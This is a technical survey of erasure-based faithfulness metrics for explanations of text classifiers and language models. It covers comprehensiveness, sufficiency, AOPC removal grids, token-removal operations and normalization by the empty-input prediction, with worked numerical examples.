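# Normalizing, combining and comparing erasure-based faithfulness metrics

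## What erasure scores measure and why they need a reference point

Erasure-based faithfulness metrics automatically test explanations of language-processing models' outputs. An evaluator deletes either the words that an explanation marks as important or all the other words, runs the model again and measures how much the output changes. The standard setting is a text classifier, which assigns a probability to each of a fixed set of classes (for a film review, "positive" and "negative") and predicts the class with the highest probability. The same method applies to large language models if the evaluator uses the probability of the model's original answer in place of the class probability.

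The explanations are either attributions or rationales. An attribution gives each token (a word or a piece of a word) a score for how much it mattered to the prediction. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) describes this as distributing credit or blame for a prediction among the input features. A rationale is a set of tokens, sentences or passages that a person or a method selects as the evidence, without scores. Keeping only the k highest-scoring tokens turns an attribution into a rationale. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019), a benchmark of seven text datasets with human-marked evidence, sets k for each dataset to the average length of its human rationales.

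### Faithfulness and agreement with people

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model's output depends on. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people, and an explanation can have either property without the other. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) gives the example of an imaginary system that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. People who use the system make better decisions because sensible-looking highlights go with correct answers, but the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached its output.

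They conclude from this that a faithfulness test should not use human judgements of an explanation's quality, and that it should not use the correct labels either, because a wrong prediction needs a faithful explanation as much as a right one. Erasure metrics meet both conditions. They measure the probability of the class the model predicted on the full text, whether or not that prediction was correct, and keep measuring the same class as the text changes.

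Agreement with human annotations and erasure scores can rank attributions differently. On ERASER's film reviews, DeYoung and colleagues compared a classifier's attention weights (internal weights the network places on tokens) with LIME, a method that fits a simple model to the classifier's outputs on altered copies of the input. Attention matched the human annotations better, with an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.417 against 0.280. LIME did better on comprehensiveness, one of the two erasure scores defined below, with 0.187 against 0.129. In *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020) ran human rationales through the erasure tests on six datasets and found that they do not necessarily score well, so they are not a safe standard either.

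### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

Let x be the full text, ŷ the class that the model predicts for it, R the rationale, and p(ŷ | …) the probability of that class on a given input. The two ERASER scores are

comprehensiveness = p(ŷ | x) − p(ŷ | x without R)

sufficiency = p(ŷ | x) − p(ŷ | R alone)

Comprehensiveness is the drop in probability after removing the rationale. A large drop means the prediction depended on the selected text. Sufficiency is the drop when only the rationale remains. For sufficiency, a small drop is better because it means the selected text supports the prediction by itself.

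Suppose a classifier gives the sentence "The acting is superb and the ending is moving" a probability of 0.95 for "positive". The results for three rationales are shown below, using invented probabilities for the shortened texts.

| Rationale | Probability without it | Comprehensiveness | Probability on it alone | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| superb | 0.88 | 0.07 | 0.91 | 0.04 |
| superb, moving | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.94 | 0.01 |
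| the, acting | 0.94 | 0.01 | 0.55 | 0.40 |

The word "superb" is nearly enough to produce the prediction, but removing it changes little because "moving" is still there. Only the two words together do well on both scores. Carton and colleagues give real examples of both kinds of mismatch. In a Wikipedia comment containing two personal attacks, the annotator had marked only one. That attack was fully sufficient for the model's prediction, but deleting it lowered the probability by only 0.001. In another case, the model had to judge how "A man sits on a couch" relates to "The man is laying down". Deleting the annotator's words, "sits" and "laying", lowered the probability by 0.999, and keeping only those two words lowered it by 0.998.

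Removing a rationale R is the same as keeping everything except R, so a rationale's comprehensiveness equals the sufficiency of the text it leaves out. The two scores still test different claims. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) point out in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that a bare rationale can mean either that the prediction depends on the selected features or that those features suffice for it, and the rationale alone doesn't show which. They also prove that the two scores can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders.

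Neither score directly measures the model's reasoning. Deleting words can leave text unlike anything in the training data or remove context that the model needed, so part of a drop may have little to do with the importance of the deleted words. For this reason, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis on explanation methods, recommends treating both scores as specific diagnostic tests and reading them alongside other properties of the explanation.

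### Signs and units

Both scores can be negative. Negative comprehensiveness means that removing the rationale made the model more confident in its prediction, which is a bad sign for the rationale. Negative sufficiency means that the rationale alone produced a higher probability than the full text, which can happen when the rest of the text contains counter-evidence. On ERASER's reading-comprehension dataset MultiRC, LIME had an average sufficiency of −0.079.

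The direction of sufficiency is the main trap in reading this literature. ERASER treats low values as good. Carton and colleagues turned the score round and cut off negative drops:

reversed sufficiency = 1 − max(0, p(ŷ | x) − p(ŷ | R alone))

Reversed sufficiency lies between 0 and 1, and higher values are better. In the example, it is 0.96 for "superb" and 0.60 for "the, acting". Comprehensiveness was also clipped at zero, but not reversed. Clipping discards some information, because a rationale that raises the probability gets the same reversed sufficiency of 1 as one that leaves it unchanged.

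Many later papers adopted the reversed form but kept the old name. *Flexible Instance-Specific Rationalization of NLP Models* (2021) states the reversal explicitly, and *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (2023) calls the same formula sufficiency. *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (2026), a study of classifiers for human-rights court cases, also reverses and clips. *DePass* (2025), which tests attributions for Llama and Qwen language models, describes sufficiency as the confidence retained, so higher is again better. In this report, "sufficiency" alone means the ERASER drop, where lower is better, and "reversed sufficiency" means the clipped complement, where higher is better.

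Papers also report scores in different units. *Hybrid Attribution Priors for Explainable and Robust Model Training* (2025) divides the comprehensiveness drop by the original probability. *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (2025) keeps ERASER's directions but subtracts log-probabilities. Deleting "superb" and "moving" from the example sentence produces a single change in the model's output, which is 0.45 on ERASER's definition, 0.47 as a fraction of the original probability and 0.64 as a difference of natural logarithms.

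### Why a score of 0.25 means little alone

Suppose a classifier gives a twelve-word review a 0.80 probability of being positive, and deleting a three-word rationale lowers this to 0.55. The rationale's comprehensiveness is the difference, 0.25. There are only 220 ways to choose three of the twelve words, so we can test them all. If the largest drop is 0.27, the rationale's score is close to the highest possible for any three-word explanation with this model and review.

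Now suppose a different classifier also assigns a probability of 0.80 to the full review and 0.55 to the review without the rationale. This classifier is so sensitive to broken sentences that deleting three random words also lowers the probability by 0.25 on average, so the rationale does no better than words chosen at random.

Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024), in *Normalized AOPC*, scored every possible token ordering of short Yelp reviews by AOPC, the average drop over a series of removal steps. The highest attainable score was around 0.3 for one model and around 0.8 for another, so an explanation scoring 0.25 would be near the maximum for the first model and far below it for the second.

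Erasure scores also need to be compared with the scores that random token rankings get. On FEVER, a dataset of claims to check against Wikipedia text, DeYoung and colleagues averaged the drops over several cut-offs. Attention weights had a comprehensiveness of 0.037, compared with 0.034 for random token scores, and both had a sufficiency of 0.122. Without the random baseline, 0.037 could be mistaken for a small but genuine effect. LIME had a comprehensiveness of 0.212 on the same model and data. On e-SNLI, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, attention had a sufficiency of 0.583, worse than the 0.487 of random scores.

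Four comparisons give a raw score a meaning, and they answer different questions.

- An empty input shows how much of the predicted probability the text is responsible for at all. The drop from the full to the empty input is the null difference. Carton and colleagues describe a model that predicts "no attack" even when it receives no words. For one harmless comment, a rationale containing nothing at all had a reversed sufficiency of 0.971, owing entirely to the model's default.
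- The best and worst orderings of the tokens mark the attainable limits, the highest and lowest scores that any attribution could reach on that model and that input. They separate a weak explanation from a model on which every explanation scores low.
- An equal amount of text puts competing explanations on the same footing. A rationale consisting of the whole text has a perfect sufficiency of 0, and its comprehensiveness is the full null difference, though it has singled out nothing.
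- A random selection gives the chance level, the score to expect from a choice made without any knowledge of the model.

A rationale can pass one of these comparisons and fail another. For example, a long rationale may capture nearly the whole null difference and still be no better than random text of the same length. The amount of text used also varies widely between studies. *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations* removes one to five tokens from short contexts and 1 to 5% of the tokens from long ones, while *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026), a study of language models with some attention layers removed, uses the top 10 to 50%. Even within ERASER's original scheme, the cut-off depends on the dataset, which makes scores incomparable across datasets, as *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (2022) notes.

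### Three uses of a score

How much correction a score needs depends on how it is used. *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (Chan, Kong and Liang, 2022) names two main applications: ranking explanation methods by their average score on a dataset, and spotting individual explanations that are unfaithful. Researchers studying training and architecture also commonly use scores to test whether one model is easier to explain faithfully than another.

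Ranking methods on one model is the least demanding use of erasure scores. On any single input, all the methods share the same full-text probability, empty input and attainable limits, so rescaling by those quantities cannot change their order. Rescaling can change the order of dataset averages because it gives some inputs more weight, but in the experiments of Edin and colleagues, the ranking within a model mostly stayed the same. They recommend skipping normalization for this purpose, but concede that they tested too few models and tasks to rule out exceptions. The methods do need to be compared on equal amounts of text, especially when one selects whole sentences and another selects scattered words. A random baseline also helps, because one method can rank above the others even when all of them perform at chance.

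Raw scores mislead most when they are used to compare models. Carton and colleagues evaluated the same human rationales on different models. RoBERTa, a pretrained neural network, was the most accurate model on nearly every dataset, yet in five of the six datasets the rationales had lower reversed sufficiency for RoBERTa than for logistic regression or random forests, two much simpler kinds of classifier. Taken at face value, these scores would mean that the same explanations were worse for the better model. Edin and colleagues argue that scores need normalizing even between two models that share an architecture and training data and differ only in their random starting points. They list eleven studies at leading venues that compared unnormalized scores across models. *Comparing Explanation Faithfulness between Multilingual and Monolingual Fine-tuned Language Models* (2024) does rescale its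 scores, dividing out the effect of an empty input to make the comparison fairer. This accounts for a model's default prediction, but it doesn't show how high any explanation of that model could have scored.

Judging a single explanation is even harder, because there is no other score on the same input to compare it with and no average over a dataset to smooth out accidents. Chan and colleagues have in mind checks in a deployed system, where an operator would want a warning about a single unfaithful explanation. A fixed threshold such as 0.25 would pass both explanations of the twelve-word reviews above. Telling them apart requires knowing the range of scores attainable for the particular model and review, and the score expected from a random selection of the same length.

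## Averaging the score over removal thresholds

A rationale has a fixed size, so deleting it gives a single comprehensiveness score. An attribution ranks every token in the text, and the evaluator has to choose how many of the top tokens to delete. The result can depend heavily on that choice, so researchers usually try several cut-offs and average the results. For comprehensiveness, they proceed as follows:

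1. Run the model on the full text and note the predicted class and its probability.
2. Rank the tokens by attribution score, highest first.
3. Remove the tokens above the first threshold, such as the top 1%, run the model again and record the drop in the probability of the same class.
4. Repeat this with larger and larger thresholds, so that each removal includes all the earlier ones.
5. Average the drops.

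The area over the perturbation curve (AOPC) is the score averaged over a set of removal thresholds, called the removal grid. The curve plots the model's probability against the amount of text removed. If a ranking puts the important tokens first, the curve falls steeply at the start and leaves a large area between it and the original probability. For sufficiency, the evaluator keeps the top tokens at each threshold and removes the rest.

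### From image regions to percentages of text

AOPC comes from image classification. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, wanted an objective test for heatmaps, which mark the parts of an image that matter to a classifier. They took the regions of an image in order of relevance, replaced each 9-by-9-pixel square with random pixel values, and recorded the classifier's score f after every replacement. With L replacements, their formula is

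AOPC = 1/(L + 1) × Σ [f(x⁽⁰⁾) − f(x⁽ᵏ⁾)], summed over k = 0, 1, …, L and averaged over all images

Here x⁽⁰⁾ is the intact image and x⁽ᵏ⁾ is the image after k replacements. The term for k = 0 is always zero, but it is still counted in the divisor. This made little difference in the original experiments, where L was 100. Samek and colleagues stopped after replacing 100 squares, which covered 15.7% of the image, because they were not interested in the order of the irrelevant regions. They also tested random orderings, and a heatmap method based on partial derivatives did worse than random on one of their three image collections.

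DeYoung and colleagues adapted the measure to text for ERASER. Average input length in their datasets ranges from 16 tokens in e-SNLI to 4,761 in Evidence Inference, so they replaced the fixed number of steps with percentages, using the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50% of tokens. Their printed formula keeps the older form, with a sum that starts at k = 0 and a divisor of |B| + 1, where |B| is the number of thresholds. If the k = 0 term again stands for the untouched input, the formula divides the sum of five drops by six.

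Later work differs on the divisor. *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* prints the same one as ERASER, while Chan and colleagues use ERASER's thresholds but divide by |B|, which gives a plain mean. The Python library ferret, which implements both scores, also takes a plain mean. The divisor cannot change the order of methods tested on the same thresholds, but it does change their scores. For example, a plain mean of 0.30 over five thresholds becomes 0.25 with a divisor of six.

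### What each grid weights

Edin and colleagues remove one token at a time until none are left and average over all N steps. The last step removes the whole text, so its drop is the null difference for every ranking. With this full grid, sufficiency equals the AOPC of the reversed ranking. On ERASER's grid the two differ, because keeping the top 1% of tokens deletes 99% of the text, whereas the first step of a reversed ranking would delete only the bottom 1%. ERASER's sufficiency therefore averages over inputs that have lost 50% to 99% of their tokens.

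In *Jacobian Scopes*, Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026) test attributions for large language models at removal thresholds of 5, 10 and 20%. They combine the three results with the trapezoidal rule, which joins neighbouring points with straight lines and measures the area under them. Because the thresholds are unevenly spaced, the drops at 5, 10 and 20% receive relative weights of 1/6, 1/2 and 1/3. The printed formula doesn't divide by the width of the range, so a constant drop of 1 would score 0.15 with the thresholds written as fractions. Also unlike ERASER's, the scores measure the log-probability of the correct next token, whether or not the model predicted it, and more negative values are better.

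In *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) remove whole steps from the reasoning that a language model writes before its answer. For each step of the output, they delete from 0 to 20% of the preceding units in order of importance and measure the drop in the step's log-probability. They plot this drop and report the area *under* the curve, so higher is better. A late step has more preceding units than an early one, so 20% means more deletions. Averaging the curves therefore requires a common scale, which an evaluator can create by interpolating between the measured points at fixed percentages. Their dataset averages range from about 35 to 349 and can't be compared with an AOPC based on probabilities.

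To see how the grids weight tokens, suppose each token in a 100-token text adds a fixed amount to the predicted probability, whatever the other tokens are. The token's contribution then counts at every threshold that removes it. The table shows how much a token at a given rank counts relative to the top-ranked token. The last row weights all steps equally.

| Removal grid | Example of use | Rank 1 | Rank 10 | Rank 20 | Rank 50 | Rank 100 |
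|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 5, 10, 20, 50% | DeYoung and colleagues | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Every token | Edin and colleagues | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.51 | 0.01 |
| 5, 10, 20%, trapezoidal rule | Liu and colleagues | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.33 | 0 | 0 |
| 10, 20, 30, 40, 50% | *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Every step up to 20% | Wei and colleagues | 1.00 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |

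ERASER's grid rewards a method for ranking the first few tokens correctly. The 10 to 50% grid gives the first and tenth tokens the same weight. The full grid still gives half weight to the token in the middle of the ranking.

The percentages also need a definition, because papers differ in which tokens they count. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, never remove the question or claim that accompanies a document, so their percentages refer to the document alone. *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* also scores the tokens of the task prompt, so its top 10% can include instructions to the model.

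On short texts, several thresholds can select the same tokens. In a 16-token input, 1% and 5% are both less than one token. Rounding up removes the top token at both thresholds and counts its effect twice, while rounding down removes nothing and adds two zeros to the average. ferret skips any threshold that selects the same tokens as the previous one, so its average may have fewer terms on short inputs.

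### Unused tokens in long texts

Averaged scores can improve with text length even when the explanation and the classifier's use of the important tokens stay the same, because many tokens in a long document may have no effect on the prediction. Suppose a classifier uses only two tokens, each contributing 0.40 to the predicted probability. In a four-token text, removing tokens in the best order produces drops of 0.40, 0.80, 0.80 and 0.80 on the full grid, an average of 0.70. In a 100-token text, 99 of the 100 steps have a drop of 0.80, so the average rises to 0.796. Sufficiency also improves, from 0.30 to 0.012, because the evaluator now removes 98 irrelevant tokens before reaching one that the classifier uses.

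The extra steps also hide differences between rankings. The next table compares a perfect ranking of the 100-token text with a poorer one that puts the two useful tokens fifth and tenth. All the scores, including the trapezoidal one, are weighted averages.

| Removal grid | Useful tokens ranked 1 and 2 | Useful tokens ranked 5 and 10 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 5, 10, 20, 50% | 0.72 | 0.56 | 0.16 |
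| Every token | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.05 |
| 5, 10, 20%, trapezoidal rule | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.07 |
| 10, 20, 30, 40, 50% | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 |
| Every step up to 20% | 0.78 | 0.54 | 0.24 |

Edin and colleagues found that normalized AOPC, which rescales each score by the best and worst attainable on the same input, changed their rankings less on long texts than on short ones. They suspect that this is due to dilution, but did not test it. Long texts may add so many steps with no effect that the raw scores and their limits converge.

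Percentage grids have a different weakness on long documents. In an article of 4,761 tokens, the top 1% is about 48 tokens, so the first step can't show whether the most important token was ranked first or forty-eighth.

### When the grid decides the winner

The choice of grid can reverse a comparison even when nothing else changes. Suppose two attribution methods, A and B, produce the following drops on ERASER's grid:

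| Tokens removed | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| Top 5% | 0.32 | 0.15 |
| Top 10% | 0.34 | 0.35 |
| Top 20% | 0.36 | 0.60 |
| Top 50% | 0.40 | 0.75 |
| Mean of all five | 0.344 | 0.380 |
| Mean of the first three | 0.320 | 0.183 |

B scores higher on the full grid, although A is well ahead on the first three steps. B would still score higher with ERASER's printed divisor of six, by 0.317 to 0.287. Its lead depends entirely on the 50% step, without which A is ahead by 0.330 to 0.288.

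The averaging rule also affects the scores. Applying the trapezoidal rule to the same five thresholds and dividing by the width of the range gives 0.363 for A and 0.544 for B. B's lead grows from 0.036 to 0.181 because the interval from 20% to 50% makes up 30 of the 49 percentage points covered.

A finds a few influential tokens immediately but little after that. B starts badly, but the top half of its ranking contains much more of what the prediction depends on. A is therefore better for highlighting a handful of words for a reader, and B is better for finding all the evidence behind a prediction. The safest approach is to choose the grid for the intended use before seeing any results, and to publish the drop at each threshold alongside the average so that readers can see whether the curves cross.

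### What it means to remove a token

A neural network needs some input in place of removed text, such as "superb" in "The acting is superb and the ending is moving". There are several ways to provide this input.

- **Deletion** closes the gap and leaves "The acting is and the ending is moving". The text becomes shorter and the later words change position. Wei and colleagues delete reasoning steps in this way.
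- **A mask token** is a placeholder that models such as BERT learn to fill in during their initial training. It keeps the other words in position. Edin and colleagues use it for most of their models, and ferret offers a choice between masking and deletion.
- **An end-of-sequence or padding token** can stand in where a model has no mask token. Edin and colleagues use the end-of-sequence token for GPT-2, which has neither a mask nor a padding token.
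- **A zeroed embedding** replaces the list of numbers that represents the token inside the network with zeros. Liu and colleagues use this in their main tests.
- **An attention mask** leaves the token in the input but prevents the network from drawing information from it. Hase and colleagues introduced this option for erasure tests.

Soft perturbation, a further variant, removes part of each token's embedding, with the amount depending on its attribution score.

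All these operations can produce text unlike the training data (out-of-distribution inputs), which the model may not have learned to handle. A sentence with missing words may look odd to a person, but it is a fair test if the model has learned to handle such sentences.

Hase and colleagues state the objection more precisely than earlier critics: people expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from its data, but on unfamiliar inputs the output also depends on the random starting weights and on design choices. Their example is a BERT model that learns to classify the sentiment of single words. Masking the only word always leaves a lone mask token, and the sentiment data never taught the model what to predict for it. Every erasure score for this model would therefore be measured against a largely arbitrary number. Earlier critics had said that one can't tell whether performance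 falls because information is missing or because the input is unfamiliar. Hase and colleagues reply that for a single trained model the cause is clear, since someone replaced the tokens and the output changed.

### Evidence on removal operations

In 2021, Hase and colleagues compared five ways of removing tokens from the inputs of BERT and RoBERTa, training ten copies of each model on a sentiment dataset and ten on SNLI, a sentence-pair dataset. They removed 20, 50 or 80% of the tokens at random and took higher accuracy as a sign that the damaged inputs were more familiar to the model. The attention mask and the mask token preserved accuracy best. Deletion lowered RoBERTa's accuracy on the sentiment data by up to 4.7 percentage points more than the attention mask did, and zeroing the embeddings lowered BERT's accuracy by up to 10.5 points more than the mask token did. The fifth method, averaging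 the model's predictions over plausible replacement words, was regularly more than ten points worse than the best one.

They then trained new models on the original examples plus a damaged copy of each, which had the same label but kept only 5, 10, 20 or 50% of the tokens, chosen at random. These models were on average 0.7 points less accurate on intact text but up to 22.9 points more accurate on damaged text. The differences between removal operations almost disappeared.

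The erasure scores were often worse for the retrained models. One explanation method tried many random selections, typically about a thousand, and kept the one with the best score. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about Wikipedia passages, its comprehensiveness fell from 0.558 for the ordinary models to 0.316 for the retrained ones. On SNLI its sufficiency, for which lower is better, rose from −0.015 to 0.154. Hase and colleagues explain that unfamiliar inputs make it easier to find selections that push a model's confidence towards 0 or 1. A good score on an ordinary model may therefore partly reflect the model's erratic behaviour on text with parts erased.

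Retraining is only possible for people who control the training, and it produces a different model, whose scores don't describe the original. Hase and colleagues also acknowledge that retraining isn't guaranteed to remove the influence of the random starting weights. Later studies have mostly kept the original model and varied or chosen the removal operation. Edin and colleagues adopted the mask token, as Hase and colleagues recommended, and they list out-of-distribution inputs as a standing criticism of all perturbation-based metrics.

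Liu and colleagues provide newer evidence from six language models in the LLaMA, Qwen and Gemma families. They ran their whole benchmark twice, with zeroed embeddings and with padding tokens. One of their own attribution methods came first or tied for first in all twelve combinations of model and dataset under padding, and the comparison with older methods stayed the same for LLaMA and Qwen. The Gemma results changed much more:

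- On LAMBADA, where the model predicts the last word of a story passage, the five attribution methods for Gemma-3 1B ranged from −0.69 to −1.67 with zeroed embeddings. With padding tokens they all scored −0.80 or −0.81.
- On German-to-English translation with Gemma-3 4B, Integrated Gradients, an established method, won with zeroed embeddings by −1.34 to −0.99 over Temperature Scope, one of the new methods and the weakest of the five. With padding tokens, Temperature Scope came first with −0.48, against −0.42 for Integrated Gradients.
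- On translation with Gemma-3 1B, removing random tokens scored −0.41 with zeroed embeddings and −0.85 with padding tokens. The best method under padding reached only −1.04, so most of that score required no knowledge of which tokens mattered.

Researchers also disagree about which token to use as filler. Liu and colleagues try to avoid tokens that mark the beginning or end of a text because these can act as attention sinks, positions that attract a large share of a model's attention whatever they contain. This is a reason not to use the end-of-sequence token, as Edin and colleagues did for GPT-2. But Liu and colleagues had to use such a token for Qwen, which has a single token for both padding and the end of a text. Because the Gemma rankings moved so far, a comparison of attribution methods on a language model is much more convincing if it holds under two removal operations.

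### Explanations without a ranking

When asked which of twelve passages it relied on to answer a question, a language model might name passages 2, 5 and 9. This explanation is an unordered set, so the only natural threshold is the whole set, and there is no curve to average. The basic comprehensiveness and sufficiency scores apply to the set directly, and the evaluator reports both along with the share of the text that the named passages make up.

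In some systems, one component selects the evidence and another makes the prediction from that evidence alone. DeYoung and colleagues treat such selections as faithful by construction and don't run erasure tests on them. This reasoning doesn't apply to the language model in the example. It had access to all twelve passages, and its list may be wrong about which ones affected the answer.

Ordering the passages makes a curve possible, but the score then depends on the order. Suppose the model gives its answer a probability of 0.90 with all the passages and 0.35 without the three it named, so the comprehensiveness of the set is 0.55. If removing passages 5, 2 and 9 in that order produces drops of 0.30, 0.50 and 0.55, the AOPC over the three steps is 0.45. If the reverse order produces drops of 0.02, 0.20 and 0.55, the AOPC is 0.26, even though the selection is the same. An evaluator who used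 the order of the passages in the document, or the order in which the model happened to list them, would be scoring a ranking that was not part of the explanation.

The evaluator can ask the model for a ranking instead. Wei and colleagues numbered reasoning steps with tags and asked for a list of the tags in order of importance, which they considered easier for a model than assigning numerical scores. The rankings were worse than those from their own method, AttriCoT, which measures the effect of removing each step. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, AttriCoT scored 217 for a 14-billion-parameter Qwen reasoning model. The best prompted ranking, from a related model that had seen a worked example, scored 154, and the reasoning model's ranking of its own steps scored at most 118. They could not get usable rankings from one of the models they tried. The comparison favors AttriCoT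 because it uses the same kind of removal as the test, but the gap is still a reason not to assume that a model can rank its own evidence.

An elicited ranking is also a new explanation, because the model produces it in response to a second request. Its AOPC measures the ranking, not the original selection, which still needs its own single score. Ranking the passages by the drop that each causes alone has the same drawback, because the order comes from the evaluator's measurements. Occluding random parts of the selected text can produce a curve without a ranking, but that curve measures something different from AOPC.

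The simplest way to compare a selected set with an attribution is to remove the same number of tokens for each. If the set consists of three passages totaling 240 tokens, the evaluator removes the attribution's top 240 tokens from the same input and compares the two drops in the model's output. Averaging the attribution's score over a grid of removal thresholds and comparing that average with the set's single score would mix removals of very different sizes.

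## Rescaling by the empty and the full input

Even when the tokens to remove and the removal method are fixed, the size of the drop depends on how much probability there was to lose. If a classifier gives "positive" a probability of 0.95 for a review and 0.50 for no text at all, the review adds 0.45. If it gives "positive" 0.94 for no text, the review adds only 0.01. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (2025) notes that researchers use sufficiency mainly to rank attribution methods, and that it remains unclear what counts as a high or low score in absolute terms. In their study of human rationales, Carton and colleagues proposed measuring sufficiency and comprehensiveness as fractions of the null difference, which is the drop in probability from the full input to an empty one.

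### Normalized sufficiency and comprehensiveness

Let N be the null difference, with negative values set to zero:

N = max(0, p(ŷ | x) − p(ŷ | empty input))

Carton and colleagues start from reversed sufficiency, which they write as Suff. Their formula rescales it so that a rationale with no tokens scores 0 and a perfectly sufficient one scores 1:

normalized sufficiency = [Suff(R) − Suff(0)] / [1 − Suff(0)]

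Here Suff(0) is the reversed sufficiency of the rationale with no tokens. The formula becomes much simpler in terms of the original drops:

1. Let s be the sufficiency drop for the rationale R, with negative drops set to zero. Then Suff(R) = 1 − s.
2. Keeping no tokens produces the full null difference, so Suff(0) = 1 − N.
3. The numerator is (1 − s) − (1 − N) = N − s, and the denominator is N.

Let c be the comprehensiveness drop, also with negative drops set to zero. The two normalized scores are then

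normalized sufficiency = 1 − s / N

normalized comprehensiveness = c / N

Normalized sufficiency is the share of the null difference that the rationale preserves by itself, and normalized comprehensiveness is the share that disappears when the evaluator removes the rationale. Carton and colleagues clip both scores to the range from 0 to 1, where higher is better. The whole text scores 1 on both, so normalization does not penalize long rationales.

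The table applies the formulas to two texts with invented probabilities.

| | Full text | Rationale alone | Rationale removed | Empty input | N | Normalized sufficiency | Normalized comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text 1 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.667 | 0.778 |
| Text 2 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.03 | 0.667 | 0.667 |

For text 1, the sufficiency drop is 0.15 and the comprehensiveness drop is 0.35, so normalized sufficiency is 1 − 0.15/0.45 = 0.667 and normalized comprehensiveness is 0.35/0.45 = 0.778. For text 2, the drops are 0.01 and 0.02, so the normalized scores are 1 − 0.01/0.03 = 0.667 and 0.02/0.03 = 0.667. Before normalization, the second rationale scored higher on reversed sufficiency (0.99 against 0.85) and lower on comprehensiveness (0.02 against 0.35). Both differences came largely from the classifier's default prediction.

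*Hybrid Attribution Priors for Explainable and Robust Model Training* divides by the original probability instead of the null difference. This ignores what the model predicts without any text, so it would give comprehensiveness scores of 0.37 and 0.02.

### What normalization changed for human rationales

Carton and colleagues tested their scores on six datasets. WikiAttack (personal attacks in Wikipedia comments), SST (short extracts from film reviews) and Movie (full film reviews) are single-text tasks. MultiRC, FEVER and e-SNLI pair a document with a question or claim. The researchers trained logistic regression, random forests, an LSTM (an older type of neural network that reads text in sequence) and RoBERTa on each dataset, and concentrated on RoBERTa because it was the most accurate.

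Normalization changed the scores most clearly in WikiAttack. Annotators had highlighted personal attacks, so they marked on average less than 5% of the words in harmless comments, compared with 35% in attacks. Yet before normalization, the rationales for harmless comments had the higher reversed sufficiency, because RoBERTa predicts "no attack" by default. Normalization sharply lowered their scores, and Carton and colleagues concluded that the rationales for harmless comments were barely more informative than empty ones. The empty rationale in the earlier example, which had a reversed sufficiency of 0.971, has a normalized sufficiency of exactly 0.

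On FEVER, removing the evidence had a larger effect when the model predicted that a text refuted a claim than when it predicted support. The two classes have rationales of similar length, so length could not explain the gap. Dividing by the null difference made the scores roughly equal, which suggests that the gap came from the model's bias towards one class. Movie and MultiRC had similar gaps, but normalization did not remove them. Carton and colleagues suggest that in these datasets the meaning of the task and the way the model learns it make rationales more comprehensive for the negative class.

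Normalization also mostly corrected the odd result that human rationales were more sufficient for weak models than for strong ones. It revealed that comprehensiveness was lower on the single-text datasets than on the paired ones. Fidelity curves, which track the scores as random tokens are removed from a rationale, suggest that the single-text datasets contain redundant evidence.

A good normalized score does not guarantee that the model classifies the rationale correctly. When Carton and colleagues ran RoBERTa on human rationales alone, accuracy rose on MultiRC and fell on SST, even though the rationales had lower normalized sufficiency on MultiRC than on SST. This is possible because only accuracy depends on the correct label. A rationale that leads the model to abandon a wrong prediction raises accuracy but lowers sufficiency.

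The scores also depended on when training stopped. RoBERTa's accuracy settled after one pass through the training data, but its normalized sufficiency and comprehensiveness kept changing, notably its sufficiency on FEVER. On MultiRC, comprehensiveness and accuracy peaked at different points in training. Most of the changes were modest, but Carton and colleagues warn that such changes could affect the result of a close comparison between models or explanation methods. Normalization cannot prevent this, since these scores were already normalized. If two models differ by a small amount, an evaluator should check whether the difference is larger than the variation between several saved versions of the same model.

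### When the null difference is close to zero

A small denominator magnifies small changes in the numerator. If the probability of text 2's rationale alone falls from 0.96 to 0.95, its normalized sufficiency falls from 0.667 to 0.333. The same drop in text 1, from 0.80 to 0.79, lowers the score only from 0.667 to 0.644. A probability change of 0.01 could come from replacing the tokens in a slightly different way, or from the model's random starting weights.

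Such texts are common wherever a model has a strong default, as with the harmless comments in WikiAttack. Normalization is therefore least stable on the texts where raw sufficiency is most misleading. Replacing probabilities with log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), doesn't help much, since the same change in text 2 then lowers its normalized sufficiency from 0.59 to 0.27.

Null differences can also be small because the model is unsure. Carton and colleagues found that logistic regression had very high normalized scores on SST, and traced this to class probabilities that were often only between 0.5 and 0.7, so the predictions on the full and the empty input differed little. However, the high scores may partly reflect real faithfulness. The SST rationales contain all the strongly positive or negative phrases, and logistic regression adds up the contributions of separate words, so removing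 those phrases should move its prediction most of the way to the default.

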